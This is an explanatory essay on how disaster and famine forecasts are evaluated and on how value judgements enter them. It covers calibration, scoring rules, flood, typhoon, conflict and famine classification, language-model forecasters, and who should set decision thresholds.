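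*Reforecasts* run today's model on past years, which can produce decades of forecasts in a few weeks. They assume that the river, its defences and the climate have not changed too much, and that the model gets only the information available on each date. The model also must not have been trained on the floods it is supposed to predict. This is especially hard to ensure with a language model, because its training data may include accounts of them. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this kind of leak as a reason to distrust claims that AI beats the best human forecasters when those claims are based on questions with known answers.

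A third approach is to score forecasts of something that can be observed more often than a disaster, such as the daily river level. This assumes that a model that predicts ordinary levels well will also predict extreme ones, and that officials know how water levels translate into harm. *AI for Anticipatory Action* (2023) notes that weather forecasts are generally more accurate than forecasts of the weather's effects on people, though aid workers find forecasts of effects easier to use. A good score for rainfall forecasts therefore doesn't show that a forecast of how many families will need shelter is reliable.

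The usual score for a quantity such as a river level is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as whether the water will exceed one metre or 1.1 metres. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that scoring across all thresholds can reverse the assessment of a language model. They gave models the early weeks of 1,339 measles seasons in the United States before vaccination, as unlabelled numbers. Two weeks ahead, more capable models made better forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. At 16 weeks the correlation was −0.42, because the stronger models had extrapolated the growth too far and put the upper end of their ranges much too high.

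The Brier score at a single threshold barely showed the problem. If the only question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, upper estimates of 5,000 and five million may lead to the same answer, but an agency ordering medicine would treat them very differently. The effect was weaker when the models were given a sentence saying that the numbers described an infectious disease, and it didn't appear for influenza. An agency therefore can't assume that the strongest model is either the best or the worst for its own hazard.

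### When early action removes the outcome

Successful aid can make a good forecast look wrong. Suppose a model correctly gives each of 20 districts a 50% chance of a food crisis if no aid is sent, which would mean about ten crises. Aid reaches every district and prevents half of them, so only five occur, and the forecast seems twice as high as it should have been. If the developers retrain the model on these outcomes, it will predict 25% for the same conditions. An agency that sends aid only when the forecast reaches 40% would then stop sending it, even though the risk without aid is still 50%.

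With floods, forecasters can partly avoid this by scoring their forecasts against the river level instead of deaths, since evacuating people doesn't lower the water. Food crisis forecasts are harder to check because aid can change household diets and market prices, which are part of what analysts measure. Forecasters could state the chance of a crisis if no aid arrives, but they could check it only in districts that received none. Those districts may be unusual, perhaps because agencies thought them safer or couldn't reach them. If an agency has too little money for all the districts above its trigger, choosing which ones get aid by lot would give a fairer comparison, though officials may find that hard to defend.

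Conditional forecasts like these are also hard to test in general. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. CERES compares its forecasts with the official hunger classification about 90 days later, but aid delivered in the meantime could have changed that classification. Pedersen says that no agency's funding trigger is connected directly to CERES, so this problem may be small for now. It would grow if agencies began to rely on the system.

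### How a value gets into a probability

Calibration errors can also come from a value judgement made during training. Suppose developers train a model to minimize squared errors but count errors on real floods five times, because missing a flood is worse. If the true chance is $p$, the weight is $w$ and the model reports $q$, its expected loss is

$$w\,p\,(1-q)^2 + (1-p)\,q^2$$

which is lowest at

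$$q = \frac{wp}{wp+1-p}$$

If the true chance of a flood is 20% and the weight is five, the model scores best by reporting 1/1.8, or about 56%. The model has learned exactly what its developers rewarded, but its report overstates the chance of a flood.

When the true chance is 9%, this model reports 33%, which is the treasurer's threshold. The treasurer would therefore evacuate at the safety officer's threshold without having changed their view of the costs. The hidden weight of five raises the treasurer's effective cost ratio from two to ten, and it would raise the safety officer's from ten to 50. Unlike belief distortion, this error doesn't depend on anyone mentioning the stakes, so asking for the forecast in a separate conversation wouldn't remove it. If the developers disclose the weight, officials can divide the reported odds by five. Otherwise they need enough outcomes to see the error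 in a reliability diagram.

Such weights are a common way to stop a model from ignoring rare events. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, gave escalations and non-escalations equal total weight when training a simple statistical model of armed conflict. Only 178 of the 968 training cases were escalations, so an error on an escalation counted about 4.4 times as much as an error on a non-escalation. With this weighting, the model would give a probability of about 50% when the true chance was 18%. The weighting suited the study, which needed only yes-or-no predictions, but an agency that published the numbers as probabilities would greatly overstate the danger.

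Ordinary squared error has no such bias. With $w=1$, the best report is $p$, and reporting any other $q$ adds $(q-p)^2$ to the expected loss. A score with this property is called *proper*. Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) summarizes language models' forecasts about an ongoing war by subtracting the average absolute error from 1, and reports an average of 0.72. On that measure, a forecaster who correctly thinks an event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.68 for reporting 20% and 0.80 for reporting 0%. We can therefore learn little about calibration from a score of 0.72.

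Costs still belong in the evaluation of decisions. The doubled flood forecasts and the constant 0% forecast have the same Brier score but lead to different costs. If the safety officer acts on the doubled forecasts, one missed flood and 41 false alarms cost 51, while never evacuating costs 100. For the treasurer, the doubled forecasts cost 22 and never evacuating costs 20. The safety officer should therefore prefer the doubled forecasts, while the treasurer would do slightly better by never evacuating.

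The two systems have equal Brier scores because the score in effect averages losses over all action thresholds from 0% to 100%. The half above 50% make sense only for someone who thinks a false alarm is worse than a missed event. Developers can train a model with a proper score and then compare the losses from its decisions, using its users' own judgments of how bad a missed event is relative to a false alarm.

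### Floods, typhoons and conflict

Few researchers check the probabilities of disaster models. Farajpoor and Narimani (2026), in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience*, examined 137 studies of AI for floods, wildfires and other hazards. Only 16 reported a method for dealing with uncertainty, and only two of those gave explicitly calibrated probabilities. For their main result, 31 studies tested the model on events it had not seen and 25 on new regions. Farajpoor and Narimani recommend checking reliability at the thresholds that people will use for action, because a model can do well on average and still forecast rare, serious events poorly.

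A number between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a tested probability. *Flood forecasting using a physics-guided conditional denoising diffusion probabilistic model* (2026) describes a system that runs its model 20 times and reports the share of runs in which each spot floods. The runs were too similar, so the probabilities were near 0% or 100% almost everywhere, with an uncertain band only a few map cells wide. The researchers warn against reading the values as calibrated frequencies, although the band still shows where the edge of the flood is uncertain.

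Humanitarian agencies have a few direct comparisons of their tools. *Evaluating impact-based forecasting models for tropical cyclone anticipatory action* (Sedhain, van den Homberg and colleagues, 2025) applied two models to Typhoon Kammuri, which hit the Philippines in 2019. One model used machine learning, and the other used a simple curve that relates hazard to damage.

| | Machine-learning model | Damage-curve model |
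|---|---|---|
| Time before landfall | 81 hours | 72 hours |
| Affected municipalities detected | 3% | 17% |
| Share of alerts that were false | 75% | 40% |

For every 100 municipalities the typhoon affected, acting on the machine-learning model would have sent help to three of them and to about nine others that didn't need it. Acting on the simpler model would have sent help to 17 and to about 11 others that didn't need it. The simpler model looks better unless a needless delivery is about six times as bad as a missed municipality, or the extra nine hours are decisive.

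Both results are poor, but they come from one storm whose path was unusually uncertain. Sedhain and colleagues say that choosing between the models requires many events. The Philippines could provide them sooner than most countries because about 20 cyclones arrive there each year, according to UNDRR's *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*. The comparison also uses yes-or-no alerts, so it doesn't show whether either model's probabilities are calibrated.

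Conflict forecasters have more data, but most of it covers places with no conflict deaths. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that 8.9% of 13,110 map squares across Africa and part of the Middle East had at least one conflict death in the year to July 2025. A forecast of no deaths anywhere would have been right for 91% of the squares. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a full range of possible death tolls for each square and month. Its forecasts, made up to a year ahead, beat benchmarks based on past conflict, but only by small margins on average. Because peaceful squares dominated the scores, the researchers added a simulation, which showed that the real gains came from regions affected by conflict.

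*The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023 to show how the widely used VIEWS system can spread predicted violence over too much of a map. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares, while a rival system, ShapeFinder, predicted this for eight squares. The actual number of such squares was seven. The example covers only one border in one half-year, and a forecast with the right number of squares could still include the wrong ones.

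Forecasts of displacement are similarly weak where agencies most need them. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (2025) describes monthly risk indices for one, three and six months ahead. The indices predicted large movements of people well but sudden increases less well. An agency usually knows about a large, continuing movement already, so a warning of a sudden increase would be more useful. The agency also can't compare a risk index with an action threshold until someone works out how often each index value precedes an event.

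### Language models as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as leading human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In a separate summer tournament, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

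These results don't establish how well the systems would forecast a local disaster. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone, and that its questions leave out problems with sparse data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection about sparse data matters for crises. Many ForecastBench questions also come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 human and machine forecasters had beaten the market price after correction for the number of tests. No prediction market covers the river district's embankment, so a system that does well by starting from market prices would have no price to use there.

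A model's stated confidence in its own answers is often much less reliable. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) found calibration errors of up to 44% among five commercial models, and most models in the triage study were also poorly calibrated. Even so, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) found that confidence ratings from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 all helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, though not as well as they could have.

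Training on real outcomes can improve calibration. In *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026), it reduced the average gap between a language model's stated probabilities and the observed frequencies from 17 percentage points to five. Supply chains provide many outcomes to learn from, but an agency that tries this with famines will have too few events, just as it does when it tests a forecast.

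### Are forecasts less reliable where monitoring is poor?

Forecast accuracy differs between places. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) cites research in which seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries were better than one-day forecasts in poor ones. It also reports that a leading AI weather model improved forecasts more in wealthier and more densely populated regions. Masi and Balestriero (2025), in *SAFE*, found accuracy gaps between countries and income groups in every AI weather model they tested.

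But a forecaster with few gauges can still be well calibrated by staying close to the base rate. The weather studies measure accuracy rather than calibration, so they give a reason to suspect that calibration is worse in poorly monitored places, but they don't show that it is.

Nemkova's conflict study compared 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the seven least-covered countries, but only 53 escalated. GPT-4o predicted escalation in none of the 120 cases from the four most-covered countries, so it missed all five escalations that occurred. Both models' predictions seem to reflect a country's reputation rather than conditions that month. These were yes-or-no predictions from old models given only a country's name and a date, so they can't show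 how well current models' probabilities are calibrated. But adding recent counts of violent events made both models' overall results worse, so missing data was not the only problem.

Local training data may help. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, tested models that sort reports of violence into categories. An ordinary small Llama model correctly sorted 79% of reports from Nigeria and 69% from Cameroon. A version of Llama trained on about 81,000 African events scored 97% and 96%.

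Poor monitoring also distorts the records that forecasters use to check their probabilities. If floods follow 75% of alerts but a third of those floods go unrecorded, the records will show floods after only 50% of alerts. A well-calibrated system would then look overconfident, and correcting it to match the records would make it understate the danger in poorly monitored areas. Before comparing calibration between regions, an agency therefore needs an independent estimate of how many events each region's records miss, perhaps from satellite images or a household survey.

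### What can be checked about a cost ratio?

Officials can check a forecast probability of 20% against records of how often floods followed such forecasts, but no outcome can show that a cost ratio of ten is correct. If the district waits and a flood comes, the officials learn something about the forecast, but not how many needless evacuations they should have accepted to avoid missing one flood.

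Users can check whether a system's thresholds match its stated priorities. Pedersen says CERES's highest alert favours catching crises because a missed warning does more harm than a false alarm. The alert goes out when the chance of an emergency is at least 50%, but under the action-threshold formula, a 50% threshold treats the two errors as equally bad. The alert also goes out when three or more warning signs coincide, so the system may be more cautious in practice, but a user can't tell how much more weight it gives to missed warnings than to false alarms.

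Some of the reasons behind a ratio are factual, such as how much pay people lose in an evacuation or how many lives it saves, and officials can check those against records. They can also check what their ratio would have led to in the past. In the district's 100 forecasts, the safety officer's ratio of ten would have led to 41 needless evacuations. If the officer finds that unacceptable, ten was too high to reflect what the officer wanted.

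## Can facts and values be fully separated?

Officials can check a 20% flood forecast against records, but someone first had to decide what counts as a severe flood, which records to use and when the model was good enough to publish. Many philosophers of science argue that such decisions require judging how bad different mistakes would be. If they are right, the forecast already contains value judgements when the safety officer and the treasurer receive it.

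### The argument from inductive risk

*Inductive risk* is the chance of being wrong whenever a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner based an argument on it in 1953:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
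4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that an embankment is sound. That may be enough to report it as sound if it protects a field, but not if it protects a hospital. Dressel's *Inductive risk* recalls a more extreme example from Rudner. Before testing the atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project scientists had to accept that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

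Rudner argued against the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging evidence or deciding whether a finding is true. Its defenders accept that values influence which questions scientists study and what people do with the answers.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. One of her cases is research on whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists must decide whether a borderline tissue sample is cancerous, and toxicologists must decide how strong the evidence of a difference between exposed and unexposed rats must be. Counting every borderline sample as cancer will raise more false alarms and burden industry with needless rules, while counting none will miss more real dangers. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) recount in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* that by 2009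 Douglas was arguing that social values belong even in an ideal of scientific reasoning.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let whoever has to act decide whether it is high enough. The engineer would report a 95% chance that the embankment is sound, and the farmer and the hospital would each apply their own threshold. The river district divides the work the same way when both officials start from the same 20%.

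Isaac Levi kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses, but he separated believing a hypothesis from acting on it. A scientist who wants only the truth can use the same standard of caution to decide what to believe, whatever the practical stakes. The engineer may believe that the embankment is sound and still agree to move the patients, because even a small chance of collapse justifies moving them.

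Gregor Betz argued in 2013 that scientists can word a finding cautiously enough that no reasonable person would doubt it. An analyst who can't defend "20%" might still be able to defend "between 10% and 40%", or "20% if the upstream gauge is working". The analyst then doesn't need to ask how bad an error would be, because the published statement is almost certainly true.

Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) reject this solution in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, a reply to Brian MacGillivray's defense of value-free risk assessment. They point out that a probability is also a claim and may be wrong. An analyst who publishes a probability of 20% has decided that the gauge records are reliable enough and that no other source of error needs checking. Running several models doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must choose which models to run and how many. In the river district, the safety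 officer's decision depended on whether model E was included.

Hedging also requires a choice. An estimate of "between 0% and 100%" is certainly correct but useless. Narrowing the range makes it more informative but also more likely to be wrong, and Hicks and colleagues argue that no formula determines the right balance. Too wide a range can also do harm, because officials who can't use it may leave people in the path of a flood.

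Levi's critics add that publishing a belief during a crisis is itself an action. If the engineer knows that officials will stand down when they hear the word "sound", the engineer is partly responsible for what follows.

In 2021, Henschen argued that critics had failed to refute either Jeffrey's reply or Levi's, though he endorsed neither. One objection to Jeffrey was that a scientist who states a probability must also state how likely it is to be right, then how likely *that* is to be right, and so on until the scientist accepts something. Henschen answered that in practice the chain is short. Doubts about individual tissue samples are included in the uncertainty of the final result, and nobody has to accept anything. If a doubt is hard to quantify, scientists can report a range. When 20 rats in 100 clearly have cancer and another ten are borderline, the rate is between 20% and 30%, however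 the pathologist classifies the borderline cases.

Henschen also favours conditional advice. If the chance of an earthquake is 5%, seismologists can tell residents to leave if they think staying through an earthquake would be at least about 20 times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. For a 20% chance of a flood, the advice would be to leave if staying through a flood is more than four times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. This advice contains only a forecast and some arithmetic, so residents judge for themselves how much worse one mistake is than the other.

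### Which versions survive?

Dressel asks whether even a perfect scientist, who knows all the available evidence and has no biases, would have to use moral values. Suppose this scientist must decide whether to use a new flood model. Dressel's threshold for using it has the same form as the action threshold. The false alarm is now using a model that is wrong, and the missed event is rejecting one that is right. Each cost $c$ combines the harm to science with the harm to everyone else:

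$$c = T\,c_{\text{science}} + (1-T)\,c_{\text{society}}$$

Suppose that using a wrong model and rejecting a right one each do 1 unit of harm to science, while for the public the harms are 1 and 9. If only science counts, $T$ is 1 and the scientist should use the model when it is at least 50% likely to be right. If science and the public count equally, the average harms are 1 and 5, and the threshold falls to 17%.

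The scientist does not have to set $T$ below 1, so Dressel concludes that value freedom is possible in principle. But if the model is almost exactly 50% likely to be right, either choice is equally good for science, and Dressel argues that the scientist should then do what is better for the public instead of choosing at random. Such ties are more common than they sound, because the evidence often supports only a range, such as 40% to 60%. A forecaster can sometimes avoid breaking the tie by publishing the results with and without the model.

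Uygun Tunç and Tunç see no place for social values in judging evidence. They argue that inductive risk shows only that scientists can be wrong, which everyone accepts, and that a moral preference can't replace missing evidence. Researchers can avoid arbitrary decisions by fixing their standard of evidence before they see the results. This keeps the stakes of a particular case from affecting its result, but whoever chose the standard still had to balance false alarms against missed discoveries.

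Rudner's conclusion is too strong, because a scientist can report a probability without deciding whether it is high enough to act on. A weaker version is still true, because people with limited time must choose definitions and models and decide when to stop checking. These choices affect which mistakes they make, and they can't report every alternative. This doesn't mean they should tilt a forecast towards safety, which would mislead anyone with different priorities.

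### How analysts classify a famine

Analysts classify famines by rules that people agreed on, even though "famine" sounds like a plain fact. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets thresholds for food, malnutrition and deaths, and looser rules for places where the evidence is weaker.

| | Famine | Famine Likely |
|---|---|---|
| Food | At least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food | Same threshold, but analysts can infer it from indirect evidence |
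| Malnutrition | At least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, judged by weight for height | Same, or at least 15% judged by arm circumference |
| Deaths | At least 2 per 10,000 people a day | Same threshold, but hospital and community records can count |
| Evidence | Reliable, normally direct, on all three | Somewhat reliable, on at least two |

Analysts exclude deaths from injuries, and the area or group must contain at least 10,000 people. If the evidence doesn't meet even the looser rules, a committee of four to six independent experts can support a finding of "Famine Likely" after weighing all the available evidence. The committee must also review every famine classification before publication.

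An IPC factsheet (2025) uses the newer terms "famine with solid evidence" and "famine with reasonable evidence". The second requires clear evidence that an area has crossed two of the thresholds, and FEWS NET adds that other evidence must suggest it has probably crossed the third. Both terms describe equally severe hunger. The 2021 manual likewise calls for immediate large-scale action in both its categories, and for more data when the evidence is weaker. Readers can therefore see how sure the analysts are without having to wait for certainty before sending food.

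### Measurement, convention and politics

According to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), a UN News report from October, a survey of two camps for displaced people in South Darfur found acute malnutrition in 38% and 30.8% of children. Both figures are above the famine threshold for malnutrition, but the IPC warned only of a growing *risk* of famine, because analysts also need evidence about food and deaths to classify a famine. The IPC's alert, *SUDAN* (2026), warns that malnutrition and excess deaths are likely to increase unless much more aid arrives.

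The malnutrition rate is a measurement with a margin of error. If the surveyors had measured 500 randomly chosen children in the second camp, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 35%, on either side of the threshold. A larger survey would narrow that range.

The 30% threshold is a convention, which no survey can confirm or refute. A camp at 29% is hardly better off than one at 31%. *Rethinking current famine classification* applies the modern threshold for deaths among young children, four per 10,000 a day, to the Dutch "Hunger Winter" of 1944–45. In March 1945, death rates in the major cities were below that threshold, even though they had risen to four times the pre-war rate among infants (about 3.4 per 10,000 a day) and seven times among children aged one to four (0.5 per 10,000 a day).

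Food rations had fallen below subsistence three months before deaths began to rise. Requiring evidence of deaths reduces the risk of declaring a famine wrongly, but it can delay confirmation until many people have died. Whoever wrote that requirement was choosing, knowingly or not, between false alarms and missed famines.

Declaring a famine has political stakes because it can shame a government that has failed to feed its people or is starving them deliberately. *Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* (2025) says this made a declaration contentious in Tigray, Ethiopia, in 2021. Figures collected by World Peace Foundation (2024) put 353,000 people there in Phase 5 that July, though the official finding was "Risk of Famine". A Reuters investigation, *An elaborate global system exists to prevent famine. It's failing* (Masri, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), reports that governments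 and rebels have obstructed the IPC to avoid declarations. The word "famine" can matter in court too. TWAILR's *Global Starvation Governance and International Law* describes how the International Court of Justice cited a March 2024 IPC brief on Gaza.

Separating measurement, convention and politics helps in judging a later accusation about Gaza. The Washington Free Beacon's *UN-Backed Famine Watchdog Quietly Changed Standards* objected that the IPC had used a 15% threshold for arm circumference instead of the usual 30%. The rate in Gaza City was 16.5%. But the 2021 manual already allowed the 15% threshold for "Famine Likely", and the two percentages come from different measurements, so they aren't directly comparable. A stronger objection is that the newer label, "Famine with reasonable evidence", sounds firmer than "Famine Likely", although the two require similar evidence.

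### Disputed data from Darfur, Yemen and Ethiopia

*Making sense of shaky data in humanitarian crises* describes two surveys of deaths in Darfur in 2004 that reached opposite conclusions. One, supported by the World Health Organization (WHO), put the death rate in the north and west above the emergency threshold. The other, by the World Food Programme (WFP), put Darfur's death rate below it. Both used the same sampling method, but the WHO survey included only displaced people and covered deaths from June to August. The WFP survey also included residents, covered deaths from February to September, and averaged its results across the whole region.

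An invented example shows how both could be right. Suppose the emergency threshold is one death per 10,000 people a day. If displaced people die at a rate of 1.5 and residents at 0.4, and a third of the population is displaced, the regional average is 0.77. By that threshold, the displaced are in an emergency but the region as a whole is not. Officials who know this can stop arguing about whose survey is wrong and discuss which death rate should determine the response.

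The dispute over Yemen in 2018 and 2019 was harder to resolve. Save the Children said the worst famine in a century was close, while Médecins Sans Frontières objected that nobody had good enough data to declare a famine imminent. They disagreed at least partly about how much evidence to demand before using the word "famine". An organisation that mainly fears a late warning will speak sooner than one that mainly fears losing its credibility, even if both have read the same reports.

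A study of three regions of Ethiopia in 2023 found 6% to 16% more child vaccinations in official reports than in the clinics' own registers. Informants said that some staff had neglected the paperwork and that others might have manipulated the figures. Discussing priorities could not correct these errors, because they were in the records themselves.

### Inside a model that predicts famine

Suppose an agency trains a model to warn of famine. The developers must choose what it will predict. Famines offer few examples to learn from. According to PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026), 2025 was the first year with two famines in the report's ten editions. Famines also account for only some of the deaths from hunger. In South Sudan, most excess deaths between 2014 and 2018 occurred in Phases 3 and 4, which are below famine, so even a perfect famine model would have missed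 the conditions in which most of those people died. WFP uses two systems to assess acute hunger, as Rose and Collins (2025) explain in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*. The developers can't avoid this choice, because the model has to predict something, but they can disclose it in a sentence.

The model then learns from *labels*, which are past IPC classifications. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*, a study by Michelson and colleagues, examined about 10,000 assessments from 2017 to 2023 and found that they tend to understate hunger. ChambanaToday, a local news site, reports that the assessments left out more than 66 million people, about one in five of those facing acute hunger. An area counts as in crisis when 20% of its people face hunger, according to UC Santa Barbara, and analysts tended to place areas just below that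 line when sources conflicted. Analysts who fear a false alarm more than a missed crisis would do this, but habit or political pressure could produce the same pattern.

Developers can limit the effect of such labels with the kind of bounds that Henschen recommends. If 150 of 1,000 past assessments were clearly crises and another 100 were borderline, the crisis rate was between 15% and 25%. Somebody still has to decide which cases are borderline, but the developers can then train the model twice, labelling those cases as crises the first time and as non-crises the second, so that users can see which forecasts depend on those labels.

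Missing data also leaves developers with a choice that they can disclose and limit but can't remove. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of 65 countries and territories had no usable data on acute hunger, partly because of restrictions on collecting or sharing it. Developers can estimate the missing values, leave those places out or flag them for a visit. Leaving them out would let a government avoid a famine warning by keeping surveyors away, so even that option isn't neutral.

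Counting errors on real crises more heavily in training inflates the predicted probabilities, as the hidden weight of five did for floods. Developers can largely remove this value judgment by using a proper score, but they must still decide whether each district or each person counts equally in it. Neither option rewards exaggeration, but a model that can't fit every place well will be most accurate in the places the score weights most. If each person counts equally, crowded cities may get better forecasts than thinly populated herding areas. Publishing the accuracy for each area would at least show who gets the worse forecasts.

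### Ambiguous words in the output

Finally, someone has to put the result into words, and agencies increasingly use language models for this. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a model applies one meaning of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion people might have had about it. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". The district used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue, so the model's interpretation determined what the phrase covered.

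An official might ask which of two districts is harder hit by hunger. One has 200,000 people, of whom 10% are short of food, and the other has 30,000, of whom 40% are. The larger district has more hungry people, 20,000 against 12,000, but the smaller one has the higher share. An assistant that names the smaller district treats the share as more important, and the official may mistake this value judgment for a factual finding. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *normative smuggling* for cases where a model replaces the user's criteria with its own and presents the result as neutral.

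People also pick one meaning of an ambiguous term, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model must often do so to be useful. They worry more about models because a single system answers so many people, its polished answers seem final, and users usually have no procedure for challenging them. An IPC classification has published thresholds and a review committee, while an assistant's interpretation of "famine" may have neither. The meaning can also become fixed when later systems reuse the answer. If the agency stores "hardest hit" as a label and trains its next model on it, that model will learn to rank districts by share.

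The paper is conceptual and draws on examples from other fields, so it doesn't establish how often models do this in crises. But developers can largely remove the problem. An assistant can state the definition it used, and give both answers when two ordinary definitions lead to different ones. It can't do this for every word, since even "district" and "hungry" have borderline cases, so a workable rule is to mention another meaning only if it would change the answer.

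### What a partial separation can achieve

Officials can use a forecast that contains value judgements if they know whether those judgements could change their decision. Suppose the river district's forecasters rerun their model with other defensible definitions, labels and ways of filling gaps, and the chance of a severe flood ranges from 12% to 28%. The safety officer, who evacuates when the chance reaches 9%, would evacuate in every case, while the treasurer, whose threshold is 33%, would always wait. The forecasters' choices don't affect either decision, so the officials can argue about their cost ratios.

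If the range were 5% to 28%, the safety officer's decision would depend on how the forecasters had built the model. The forecasters would need to explain which modeling choice produced the 5%, and the officer could ask whether that choice was reasonable.

This check covers only the alternatives the team thinks to try, and a team with a shared blind spot will miss the same ones every time. Outsiders can find some of these if the agency publishes the measurements behind its conclusions. For example, a critic who thinks the IPC's death-rate threshold for famine is reached too late can apply a lower one to the same survey only if the agency has released the death rate as well as the famine classification.

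## Who should set the priorities, and how should the advice be laid out?

When the safety officer and the treasurer accept the same forecast but still disagree, someone has to decide which cost ratio the district will use. That could be the official on duty, the agency setting the ratio in advance, the funder who pays for the buses, the people who live by the river, or the company that built the software.

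### Who could set the cost ratio?

Developers already set a default cost ratio, knowingly or not, whenever a user states none. They can test it on thousands of cases, which a small district can't, and a cautious default protects users who have never heard of a cost ratio. But a developer doesn't know what an evacuation costs in this district, and its residents can't vote the company out. A company that expects lawsuits over missed floods but not over needless evacuations also has a reason to set the ratio higher than its customers would.

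LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked US clinicians who should set the confidence level below which an AI that prescribes drugs must hand a case to a clinician. Only 5.3% chose AI companies. A combined 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or bodies representing several groups, though no single option had a majority. Setting the confidence level is a value judgement, like setting an action threshold. A level of 95% implies that a wrong prescription is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary review.

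The official on duty knows things that nobody could have written into a plan, such as that the shelter has lost its heating. They can decide within minutes, and the public knows whom to hold responsible. But the district's priorities then depend on who is on duty. If the safety officer and the treasurer worked alternate nights, the same 20% forecast would lead to an evacuation one night but not the next. Pressure can also change people's values. Persson and Tinghög found in 2023 that people short of time leaned towards equal outcomes over efficient ones. An official may also give extra weight to avoiding whichever mistake is more likely to lead to an inquiry.

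An agency can settle the ratio months before a storm, when it has time to study what different ratios would have led to in its own past cases. When a storm approaches, staff would only have to compare the forecast with the threshold. But like any trigger agreed in advance, the threshold can't allow for circumstances its designers never considered.

Funders pay for false alarms, so it is fair for them to limit spending. But a spending limit can set the cost ratio without anyone discussing it. If a funder will pay for 20 evacuations over the period of the district's 100 forecasts, the district would use them on the 20 forecasts of 20% or more. That puts its threshold between 10% and 20% and its cost ratio between four and nine. A funder who cares how the district treats a missed flood should say so openly, and one who only wants to control costs should publish the ratio that the budget implies.

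The people in the flood's path have the strongest moral claim to set the priorities, because they suffer from both mistakes. In *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) quote a participant in a consultation at Kakuma refugee camp in Kenya, who said "we refugees are the ones affected". They distinguish between consulting people to build a better system and giving them authority over it. They admit that giving people authority is rare, and that agencies have ignored some communities' views before.

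Asking people is slow, and they won't all agree. A labourer who loses two days' pay in an evacuation may want a lower ratio than a neighbour whose mother can't walk. A simple vote could also be unfair. If 8,000 people on the hill risk a day of closed roads and 6,000 in the lower town risk drowning, the people on the hill could outvote those in the lower town. Individuals can apply their own ratios when they decide whether to stay with relatives for the night, but the district has to make one decision about the buses and the hospital.

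The agency should probably set the ratio in advance, after consulting the people at risk and giving them a way to contest it. The funder would set the budget, and the developer would disclose the software's default. The official on duty could depart from the agreed ratio but would have to record why. This arrangement would keep most of the speed of a fixed rule and leave an elected body, or at least a public one, answerable for the priorities.

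### Copying a trusted person's priorities

DARPA, the US defence research agency, took a different approach with In the Moment, a programme it announced in 2022 for triage on the battlefield and after mass-casualty disasters. Experienced medics disagree about such triage, and there may be no agreed right answer. Researchers measure the attributes that guide a trusted person's decisions, build an algorithm that decides in a similar way, and test whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an algorithm whose attributes match their own. The 62 triage scenarios by Hu, Ray and colleagues, with attributes such as fairness and moral desert, belong to this line of work. The team showed that prompts could move open models such as Mistral and Llama 2 towards a chosen attribute.

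If this works, a hospital could replace a model's unexplained default with the priorities of a doctor it trusts, though it would still have to choose the doctor. In the river district, a model copying the safety officer and one copying the treasurer would give opposite advice at 20%, just as the two people do. A model that copies someone's decisions can also copy their factual mistakes. A medic may treat chest wounds first because of a considered priority or because the medic overestimates how often they kill, and an algorithm trained to match the medic's choices would reproduce either. People's willingness to delegate to a system doesn't show that it is free of such mistakes, since they may readily trust one that shares their errors.

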